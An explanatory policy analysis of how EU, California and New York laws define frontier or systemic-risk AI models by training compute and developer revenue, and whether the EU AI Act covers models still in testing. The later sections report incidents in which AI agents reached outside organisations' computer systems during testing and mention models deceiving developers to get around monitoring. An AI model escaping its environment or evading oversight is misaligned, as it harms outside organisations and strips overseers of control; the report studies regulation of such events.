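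Distillation also weakens the measure, because a small model can learn from a large one without the large model's training compute counting toward its own. The small model's legal status may depend on who does the distilling. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines keep smaller variants in the general-purpose category if the larger models they came from qualified. This follows from the Commission's view that whatever a provider develops from its main training run is still the same model. If the same reasoning applies to systemic risk, a company's compact version of its own flagship model would stay in the stricter class. But there would be little reason to exclude the large model's compute if every distilled model inherited its status. A different company that trained a small model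 on the flagship's outputs would have a stronger argument for staying outside the stricter class.

The measure also leaves out computation after release. A "reasoning" model can work through a problem at length before answering, and an operator can run it many times and keep the best result. Both can improve the answers without further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model does enough computation at the time of use, though these figures are illustrative and were not measured in a particular model. This kind of computation is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for AI computing capacity as a whole.

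The Commission's cumulative count generally includes the additional training that teaches models to reason, but it excludes the computation used when customers run the finished model. A customer may get much better work from a model by letting it reason for an hour instead of a minute, but this doesn't change the model's legal class. Caputo was therefore only partly right that the Act's phrase about compute "used for training" would have to be stretched quite far to cover the source of reasoning models' abilities.

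### The case for using compute anyway

Compute has a large advantage over capability tests because developers know it before the model exists. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better only once it is on the market. A rule based purely on tests would therefore apply only after training, and perhaps only after release. With a compute threshold, the Commission learns about a model while there is still time to ask how the developer will test and secure it.

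The threshold is also easy to check. Almost every company that trains a model can tell that the model is far below 10^25 FLOP without running any benchmarks. Epoch's average error of 2.2 therefore seems less serious. It could easily put a model near the threshold on the wrong side, but it would not put the Lyon company's insurance model above the threshold with Llama 3.1 405B.

Critics of the threshold tend to accept it as a first filter. Ansari calls compute thresholds necessary but not sufficient, and Kumar and Manning describe them as a way to find models that deserve closer attention. On paper, the Act follows this approach, because it lets providers contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold.

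The weak part of the defence is designation, which only helps if the Commission notices the model and has the staff to evaluate it. The Commission might notice an efficient model from a little-known laboratory only after thousands of businesses had started using it. There is no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), summarising a report on an internal Commission note, lists systemic-risk criteria among the work the Commission had given lower priority. If the Commission rarely designates anything, the 10^25 threshold is much closer to a fixed boundary than lawmakers intended.

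### Have developers trained smaller models to stay below the threshold?

There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has chosen the size of a training run because of the 10^25 threshold. Kumar and Manning mention that rules like the EU's could make releasing models above a threshold less attractive, but they give no example. Ansari cites research on how developers could technically reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold, but names no company that has done so because of one.

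If developers were avoiding the threshold, an unusual number of models might fall just below it. Epoch's list has six models just above it, between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model was slightly below the threshold, but Meta was probably not avoiding the rules, because it also trained the 405-billion-parameter version, which was far above the threshold. Epoch's estimates are also too rough to show whether models cluster just below the threshold, because such a cluster would be hard to distinguish from the 22 models that Epoch cannot confidently place on either side.

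## Frontier models and frontier developers in California and New York

In California and New York, a general-purpose model is a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In the EU, a provider can contest its model's classification, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Neither is possible in the two states, where a general-purpose model's classification depends only on the amount of computation used to train it. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have more obligations than those with less.

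Lawmakers reached this definition through a series of drafts between 2023 and 2026. They kept the 10^26 threshold in every draft but changed how much a developer also had to spend or earn before the rules applied.

### The 2023 executive order and SB 1047

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 brought a training-compute threshold into American rules. It required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order set no financial threshold. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

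In California, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill SB 1047 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but added a second condition, that training had cost more than $100 million. Wiener presented this condition as a way to exempt startups. The bill also excluded biological models trained with less compute, because it set no lower threshold for them.

Anthropic's figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024, so the two conditions covered much the same models at first. As computing got cheaper, more models would have met the compute condition without meeting the cost condition. If the price halved, a developer could use almost 2 × 10^26 operations and still stay outside the bill.

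Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it focused only on "the most expensive and large-scale models" and warning that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law that used the same compute threshold and added a revenue test. The two decisions are partly consistent, because he had also objected to how strict SB 1047 was, and the later law requires much less of developers. But it does not address the smaller models he had warned about.

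### How a revenue test got into SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had no money test in early July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, describes the bill as applying to anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill covered all of that developer's foundation models, including the small ones.

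At the hearing, the committee added a condition that the developer's annual revenue exceed $100 million, a figure it took from a transparency proposal Anthropic had published nine days earlier. The committee cited a report by the working group Newsom had set up after his veto, which found that training compute was an imperfect measure, best used as a first filter. That finding is an odd reason for a revenue test, which exempts companies regardless of what their models can do. The same report also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The committee's other reason, sparing smaller startups, explains the change better.

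By September the bill had changed again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in a second analysis that the authors had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The revenue threshold rose to $500 million, which exempted companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the heavier duties. The bill also no longer covered large companies' smaller models.

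The September text is also wider in one respect. It places at least some duties on every developer above the compute threshold, whereas the July version placed none on those below the revenue threshold.

### What became of New York's clause on distilled models

A small model distilled from a large one can end up far more capable than its own training compute suggests. New York legislators tried to deal with this in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which they passed in June 2025. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), there were two ways to be a frontier model:

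- training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, or
- the developer made the model by distilling one of those models, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

An earlier draft published by the New York State Senate set no $5 million minimum cost for distilled models, so a model that a student distilled from a frontier model for a few hundred dollars would also have counted as a frontier model.

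The clause covered less than it seemed to because all the duties fell on a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. If a startup had spent $6 million distilling another company's flagship model, the result would have been a frontier model, but the startup would have had no duties until it had made about 17 such models. In practice, the clause would mostly have covered compact models made by the companies that had also built the large ones.

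Tech industry groups including NetChoice lobbied against the bill in the legislature and lost. They then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). In December 2025 she proposed replacing the bill's entire text with that of California's law. City & State (2025) reported that lawmakers thought the California law was too watered down.

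Hochul signed the Act on 19 December after the legislature agreed to amend it. She wrote in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This criticism is only partly fair to the distillation clause, which had a definition and a dollar figure. But the definition depended on the small model having "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the large one, and developers could have disputed what that meant.

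The amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the 2025 text and copied California's definitions almost word for word. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition. There is no sign that anyone singled out the distillation clause, which may have been dropped only because the whole text was replaced.

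Under the amended Act, companies that had spent over $100 million on compute but earned less than $500 million have lighter duties than before. The Act also now covers developers that pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, which it didn't before. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because companies would face fewer conflicting rules. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

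| Text | Models covered | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | None |
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | All foundation models of a developer that has passed 10^26 | None |
| SB 53 after the July hearing | The same | Revenue over $100 million |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | Over 10^26, counting later training | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
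| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Over 10^26 and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Same as SB 53 as signed | Same as SB 53 as signed |

### The four definitions in SB 53

The definitions in SB 53 build on one another. The wording below comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the Act.

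A **foundation model** is an AI model trained on "a broad data set", designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The definition excludes models trained only on gene sequences, however much compute their training used. The 2023 executive order covered these models, and leaving them out is a gap in the Act because it is partly about biological weapons.

A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The Act leaves unclear whether the count includes compute used to generate synthetic training data,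 which generally counts in the EU.

A **frontier developer** is someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use the amount of compute that defines one. A laboratory is therefore a frontier developer from the day it starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, months before the model exists. It does not have to publish a report on the model until it releases the model to others.

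A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Counting their revenue stops a large company from avoiding the definition by moving its models into a subsidiary that sells nothing. But if a large company funds an independent laboratory and holds only a minority stake without control, its revenue would not count toward the laboratory's total. The wording leaves this possible, but there appears to be no public evidence of a company choosing its structure for this reason.

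The wording is less clear about companies that fine-tune somebody else's frontier model. Suppose a start-up uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune an openly available model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. The resulting model seems to exceed the threshold, because the count includes the original training run. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to compute that "the person has used", and the start-up has used very little, so the better reading is that it isn't a frontier developer. Three business groups had asked for the bill to say clearly who is responsible for a modified model, and Cooley still advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether they are covered. The EU gives such companies a numerical threshold, a third of the original compute.

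New York adds two limits of its own. The Act covers a model only if somebody develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in the state, and it exempts New York universities doing academic research.

### Which developers owe what

Both laws are about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

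The table combines SB 53 with the amended RAISE Act, whose text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its languages and intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Yes | Yes |
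| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers (California only) | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of any assessed risks from using models internally | No | Yes |
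| File a statement of ownership and pay towards the regulator's costs (New York only) | No | Yes |

Some guides to the law get the middle of this table wrong. For instance, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* applies the requirement to summarize risk assessments to every frontier developer, but the statute applies it only to large ones.

Both states place some duties on all frontier developers, but their penalties apply only to large ones. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller frontier developer that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law without risking a fine under it. The main exception is California's whistleblower rules, which let employees of any frontier developer sue over retaliation.

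### Three developers

The last column assumes that 2 × 10^26 operations cost about $200 million, as they would have at 2024 prices.

| Largest training run | Annual revenue | Status under current law | Under New York's June 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Large frontier developer | All duties |
| 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | Frontier developer | All duties |
| 9 × 10^25 | $10 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

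Lawmakers had in mind the company with $2 billion in revenue. It has to write a framework and follow it, or face penalties.

The company with $50 million in revenue may have trained a model identical to its larger competitor's, but it has to publish little more than a list of facts that most developers already put in their release notes. It doesn't have to say whether it tested if the model could help someone make biological weapons, or whether it has a plan in case the tests show that it could. New York's original text would have treated the two companies the same, because the smaller one had also spent enough on compute to be covered. In California, the version of SB 53 that followed the July hearing would not have covered the smaller company.

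The company with $10 billion in revenue has no duties under either law, although its model used nine times the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. A little over 10^25 further operations of reinforcement learning, about a ninth of the total so far, would make the model a frontier model and the company a large frontier developer. If the company started training a larger model instead, it would become a frontier developer immediately, but the existing model would stay outside the rules on frameworks and reports because those apply only to frontier models.

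A developer could stop a run at 9 × 10^25 for this reason, but no public evidence shows that anyone has. The record in New York does document the industry lobbying for a different law, which is a way to stay outside a definition without changing the model.

### Regulating companies or regulating models

The best argument for regulating companies is that much of what makes frontier AI dangerous or safe happens at the company level. One security team protects all of a laboratory's models from theft. The same managers decide whether to use an unreleased model for internal research, and an employee with a concern needs protection whichever model it involves. Rules that apply model by model are poorly suited to these matters. A company test is also harder to escape by splitting a training run or distilling a model, and outsiders can often check a developer's revenue, while its training compute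 may be secret.

In July 2025, both before and after the hearing, SB 53 was still consistent with this reasoning, because a developer that qualified had duties for all its foundation models. The Act as signed uses revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties, but most of those duties apply only to individual models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large laboratory therefore doesn't need a separate report for a compact model distilled from its flagship.

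Revenue is also a poor measure of whether a company is dangerous. California's working group warned that a threshold based on the developer could miss important companies, because small ones can build influential and risky models. It could also catch huge companies in other industries that are just trying AI out. SB 53 avoids the second problem by also requiring 10^26 operations, so a supermarket chain with $10 billion in revenue that fine-tunes a chatbot for its customers isn't covered.

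The first problem remains. A new laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend much of it on one very large model and have nothing to sell. Investment isn't revenue, so the laboratory would have only the lighter duties. Even after its sales grew large, the heavier duties wouldn't apply until the following January, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. New York's original test was much better suited to this case because it counted spending on compute.

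The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations made a similar argument against SB 53, asking that it "focus on model risk, not developer size". Their members include some of the largest technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals bore the same costs. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the groups' example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, supports it less well than they suggest. DeepSeek reports that V3, the model underlying R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is about a thirtieth of the law's compute threshold, so the law would not have covered the model even without the revenue test.

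The committee's September analysis lists R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but R1 would not have qualified as one under the bill the committee was analysing. Training compute has known weaknesses as a measure of capability, and in this case the legal meaning of "frontier" is very far from the everyday one.

### Should small firms be spared?

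Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it exempts smaller companies that are "less likely to develop powerful models". California's legislators similarly said in the Act's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also conceded that these companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation might then be needed.

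This reply is convincing for companies below the compute threshold. A ten-person firm that trains a modest model shouldn't have to write a plan for preventing catastrophes it can't cause, and if the law required one, the firm would probably copy a template.

The case for a revenue test is much weaker for companies above the compute threshold. A developer that has used more than 10^26 operations has already built a powerful model, so it can't be spared on the ground that it is unlikely to build one. If it could find $200 million for compute, it can also afford a few people to assess the risks and write up the results, so its size is no reason to spare it either. The revenue test therefore gives relief to the companies that need it least, though there may be very few of them at present.

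A better compromise would have kept the lighter tier for small developers and measured size by spending on compute, as New York first did, or by revenue and investment together. Measuring spending has problems too, since New York's 2025 text had to value compute at average cloud prices, leave the estimate to the developer and count only the final training run. But a spending test would have covered well-funded laboratories with no customers.

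### The federal bills, and the UK

Congress has not passed its own definition. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which follows the states in sorting developers by size. Its requirements, which include independent audits, would vary with that size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Franklin described the target as a "handful of companies". California dropped audits from SB 53 in September 2025, so a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier could face more requirements than it does under state law.

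The newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on two other major proposals that existed by December 2026. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Under duties like these, a developer that barely met the definition would face a far heavier burden than in California, where it mainly has to publish documents. The exact wording would therefore come under more pressure, and developers would be more tempted to redesign around it.

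People are already arguing over where to set a federal threshold. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and that Sacks expected it to cover startups. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 matters a lot. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, about three times as many models will have passed the lower threshold as the higher one by the end of 2026, and a well-funded startup can afford to reach the lower one. Lighter requirements for smaller developers could answer much of Sacks's objection without changing the threshold.

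The UK has no statutory definition of a frontier model, so a developer there has no threshold to calculate and no duties that depend on one. The nearest equivalent is the Bletchley Declaration, a political statement that governments signed at a British-hosted summit in November 2023. It describes frontier AI largely as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This is close to the EU's test for high-impact capabilities, but the declaration sets no numerical threshold and has no legal consequences.

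## Whether EU rules reach a model still in testing

The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models still in research or prototyping, whereas in California a laboratory becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts a large enough training run. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached outside organisations' computer systems during testing. If the EU exception covered the models involved, they were not yet legally general-purpose AI models, and their developers had no duties for them under the AI Act's chapter on such models. Those duties include managing the risk of losing control of a model, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists among the large-scale harms that providers must address.

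### The texts against coverage

The last clause of Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Placing on the market means first making a model available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

Article 2(8) is broader than Article 3(63) and explicitly covers testing. Under it, the whole Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. (Companies put AI systems into service by supplying them for first use, including their own use in the EU.) Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

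The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* help page for companies supports Scannell. It describes research, development and prototyping before release as "not subject to this regulation".

Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", meaning planned trials of AI systems outside the laboratory. For high-risk systems, a developer must submit a plan to the authorities, obtain users' informed consent and ensure that the outcomes can be reversed or disregarded. An accident in which an agent reaches another company's computers is not a planned trial. Oddly, a developer needs approval for a planned trial on volunteers but may have no duties under the Act when a test affects strangers.

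### The texts for coverage

The Commission told Soares that the duties for each of the most advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the same period and require the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout it, before and after release.

In its guidelines, the Commission bases this on recitals 114 and 115, which refer to measures along the "entire" lifecycle of a model. Neither the recitals nor the guidelines can override an article, and the passages the Commission quotes don't specify when the lifecycle begins.

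Article 52 gives the Commission better support, because providers usually have to notify it of a model with systemic risk before training starts. That duty would make little sense if the Act did not cover models until their release. A developer could reply that notification is a single administrative step for companies planning to sell a model, and that nothing in Article 52 makes the other duties apply earlier. The Act also defines a provider as someone who both develops a model and places it on the market, so a company that has released nothing may not yet be a provider.

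OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the code's commitment to manage systemic risks during development, before a model is on the market. The code can't extend the Act's scope, but signing it makes it harder for the two companies to argue that nobody expected them to manage risks at that stage.

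### If the developer releases the model later

The two sets of texts are easiest to reconcile if the duties apply only to models that reach the market, but cover how the developer trained and tested them. Under this reading, the Commission could not enforce anything during testing. Once the developer released the model, it would have to show that it had managed the risks from the start of pre-training, and the Commission could ask about an incident from months earlier.

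Recital 25 fits this reading fairly well. It exempts product-oriented research and testing before release, but requires compliance once a resulting system goes on the market or into service.

The reading has strange results, though. Suppose two laboratories each lose control of a model in March, with the same damage to outsiders. One fixes its model and releases it in June, and the other shelves its model for good. Only the first would ever have to answer for the March test, even if the second went on testing new models in the same badly secured environment. Shelving the second model keeps it from the public but doesn't help the organisations it had already affected. The Commission would also have no power to act in March, when it could do the most good.

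### If an earlier version is already on sale

The Commission's case is stronger if the developer was testing a further-trained version of a model already on the market. Under the guidelines, both versions are the same model because they come from the same pre-training run. The tests therefore come after the model's release, so neither exception applies.

But coverage would then depend on whether the developer had started a new pre-training run, which outsiders may not know and which is a poor guide to how dangerous a test is. In principle, a developer could keep its riskiest experiments outside the rules by running them only on separately pre-trained models that it never sells. This would be expensive, and there is no public evidence that any developer has done it for this reason.

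The outcome of the OpenAI case could depend on this distinction. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, in which the company found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. If that model came from the same pre-training run as a product on sale, the guidelines would cover it. If not, the Commission would need another argument for covering it, such as how OpenAI used the model internally.

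| Model being tested | Articles 2(8) and 3(63) read literally | The Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a model already on sale | Covered, if it counts as the same model | Covered |
| Newly pre-trained model, released later | Not covered during testing | Covered from the start of pre-training |
| Newly pre-trained model, used only for research and never released | Not covered | Unclear, because the lifecycle has begun but there is never a release |
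| Newly pre-trained model, never released but used in the company's ordinary work | Disputed | Covered if the work is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU |

A court would probably protect the developer in the third case, because Article 2(8) is clear. The first case seems the safest for the Commission.

### When internal use counts as placing on the market

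A company can place a model on the market without selling it. Under recital 97, a provider does this when it builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, but only if the processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

If a laboratory connects an unreleased model to its software tools and lets engineers in its Dublin office use it to write code, it has arguably put an AI system into service in the EU, and so placed the model on the market. Article 2(8) would then no longer exempt later tests of that model. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than treating any business use of a model as "placing on the market", which would remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service".

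The argument that EU rules apply is weaker if only staff in California use the system, because "putting into service" means use "in the Union". But the Act also covers AI systems abroad whose output is used in the EU, so sending code the system wrote to a Dublin office might be enough for the Act to apply. A developer that wanted to stay outside the rules could keep the system and its output away from its European offices. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this.

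Recital 97 also limits the research exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model used both to help with experiments and to draft contracts would therefore lose the exception. The exception is harder to apply when research is itself the business, as when a company uses one model to help build the next.

Article 2(6) of the Act permanently exempts models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo suggests borrowing a distinction from EU chemicals law, which separates small, controlled scientific work from research aimed at products. Under that distinction, training a model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would count as scientific research, while making better use of chips would count as product research. Pistillo concedes that the line is unclear, since CERN's particle collider is scientific but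 not small. Testing a model that a company intends to sell looks like product research, so the company could rely only on the temporary exemption in Article 2(8).

### Does an escape bring a model within the Act?

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the AI Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. As an example, the official cited the OpenAI incident, which affected Hugging Face's customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

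The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but the Act doesn't contain one. A company places a model on the market by supplying it, and puts a system into service by supplying it for its intended purpose. If a model gets out by accident, nobody has supplied it. Scannell calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. The Act's definition of systemic risk does mention a significant impact on the EU market, but that definition describes the dangers providers must manage and doesn't determine which models are covered.

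The Commission might have a stronger case if it argued that the model affects people's rights. If a test exposed the personal data of customers in the EU, the developer could hardly claim that its internal process did not affect their rights. The Commission would still have to show that the model was not being used solely for research.

The official's position is also hard to reconcile with what the Commission told Soares. If the duties apply from the start of pre-training, the Commission can act before any escape. The official may have been describing when the Commission would choose to enforce the Act, rather than when the Act applies.

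Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori describes the Act as "product legislation" and compares the problem with EU product liability law, which gives manufacturers a possible defence if they never meant a product to leave their control. For AI, Gori asks whether lack of intent should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the provider did to prevent the model's escape. Examining the provider's precautions would be much more useful than asking whether the escape amounted to a kind of sale.

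### The Commission's inquiries

The OpenAI incident came to light in July 2026, just days before the Commission could fine model providers. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes a trade body for small technology firms calling the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". The duties had been in force for a year, but a company could still object to a fine for something it did before the Commission could impose one.

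The Commission sent formal requests for information in late August but did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them (interview summarised in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). She later said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

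The Commission could ask about any of these subjects for a model already on sale, so the requests don't commit it to a position on models in testing.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office wanted more detail about the incidents and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, which suggests it expects effects in the EU to matter legally.

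On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by then. The reports do not mention a similar investigation of Google, which disclosed its own incident in September.

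Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is better than the one about escape because it concerns what the companies did, and the Commission wouldn't have to show that an accident amounted to a commercial release. But it depends on the Commission's view that the duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which no court has yet considered.

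The Commission may already have applied that view to the duty to report serious incidents. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report required under the Act about another testing incident, in May. If the Act did require that report, the Commission must believe that the Act's duties cover at least some models during testing.

### What the Commission could order

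Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the Commission already has the legal powers it needs but that the AI Office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. However, one of the powers Benifei lists, restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", does little about a model that nobody outside its developer can use.

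Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. That power would be more useful here, although a developer could dispute it on the same grounds as the duties.

Another weakness, according to Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is that a provider can tell regulators it has shut down the model in question and is now using a different one. Pandit would like regulators to clarify which safeguards they could demand for the future, such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such an order would apply to how the company tests its models, so it would still be useful after the company had replaced the model that escaped.

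### How California treats the same model

Most of this argument doesn't arise under California's SB 53, because the law regulates developers from the start of training. Pistillo also quotes its requirement that large frontier developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. That duty applies even if the model isn't on the market or the company's work counts as research.

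But SB 53 covers few of the incidents that such a model might cause. Loss of control is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that exposed another company's files would usually cause neither, and would fall well short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It might be reportable if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. In most cases, the state could ask only whether a large developer had followed its own published safety framework.

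Other laws can fill some of the gap in both places, since hacking can be illegal whether or not the software involved is for sale. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. The company calls the case completely without merit.

### Why a market test suits products better than models

A badly wired toaster can't electrocute a customer until somebody sells it, so regulators can wait until the manufacturer is ready to sell and leave its workshop to workplace safety law. The date of sale is also easy to establish, and researchers can build bad prototypes without asking permission. The same approach works for much AI software. For example, a program that screens job applications doesn't reject anyone until an employer starts using it.

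An AI agent with access to a network can affect outsiders while its developer is still testing it. Developers also use powerful models internally before release. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and cites a 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. The riskiest period may therefore come before release, when a model's safeguards are unfinished and testers are deliberately looking for dangerous abilities. If a company decides a model is too dangerous to sell, the model may stay outside the EU's definition for as long as the company uses it only for research.

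The best argument for leaving testing unregulated is that developers need to find problems before the public does. If every failed test could lead to a fine, companies might run fewer tests or stop disclosing what went wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed incidents voluntarily, but according to Euronews, the independent experts who advise the Commission warned in October that many incidents may be going unreported.

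This argument is strongest against applying the whole chapter to unreleased models, and most of the chapter could wait until release. For example, a company with no customers yet doesn't need to write documentation for them. But it can't wait until release to secure the test environment, or to tell the authorities if a model has got into someone else's computers.

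## How lawmakers change a definition that no longer fits

Legislators can fix a definition that is too wide or too narrow by passing a new law, letting a regulator change the definition, or having an agency advise them at fixed intervals. The EU passed a new law in 2026 to redefine "safety component". The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by itself. California relies on yearly advice for its frontier-model definitions.

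### A new law on "safety components"

Under the AI Act, software inside a product such as a lift or a medical device is generally high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The Act originally defined a safety component as one that "fulfils a safety function", or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". It did not define "safety function".

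The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept this wording and added that a component fulfils a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to health and safety. A new paragraph in Article 6 excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience, service efficiency or quality control. The next paragraph removes this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

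Lawmakers changed the old definition because it left providers unsure whether their systems qualified and risked classifying more systems as high-risk than the danger justified, according to recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the same amendment. The recital adds that software does not have a safety function merely because it runs inside a regulated product.

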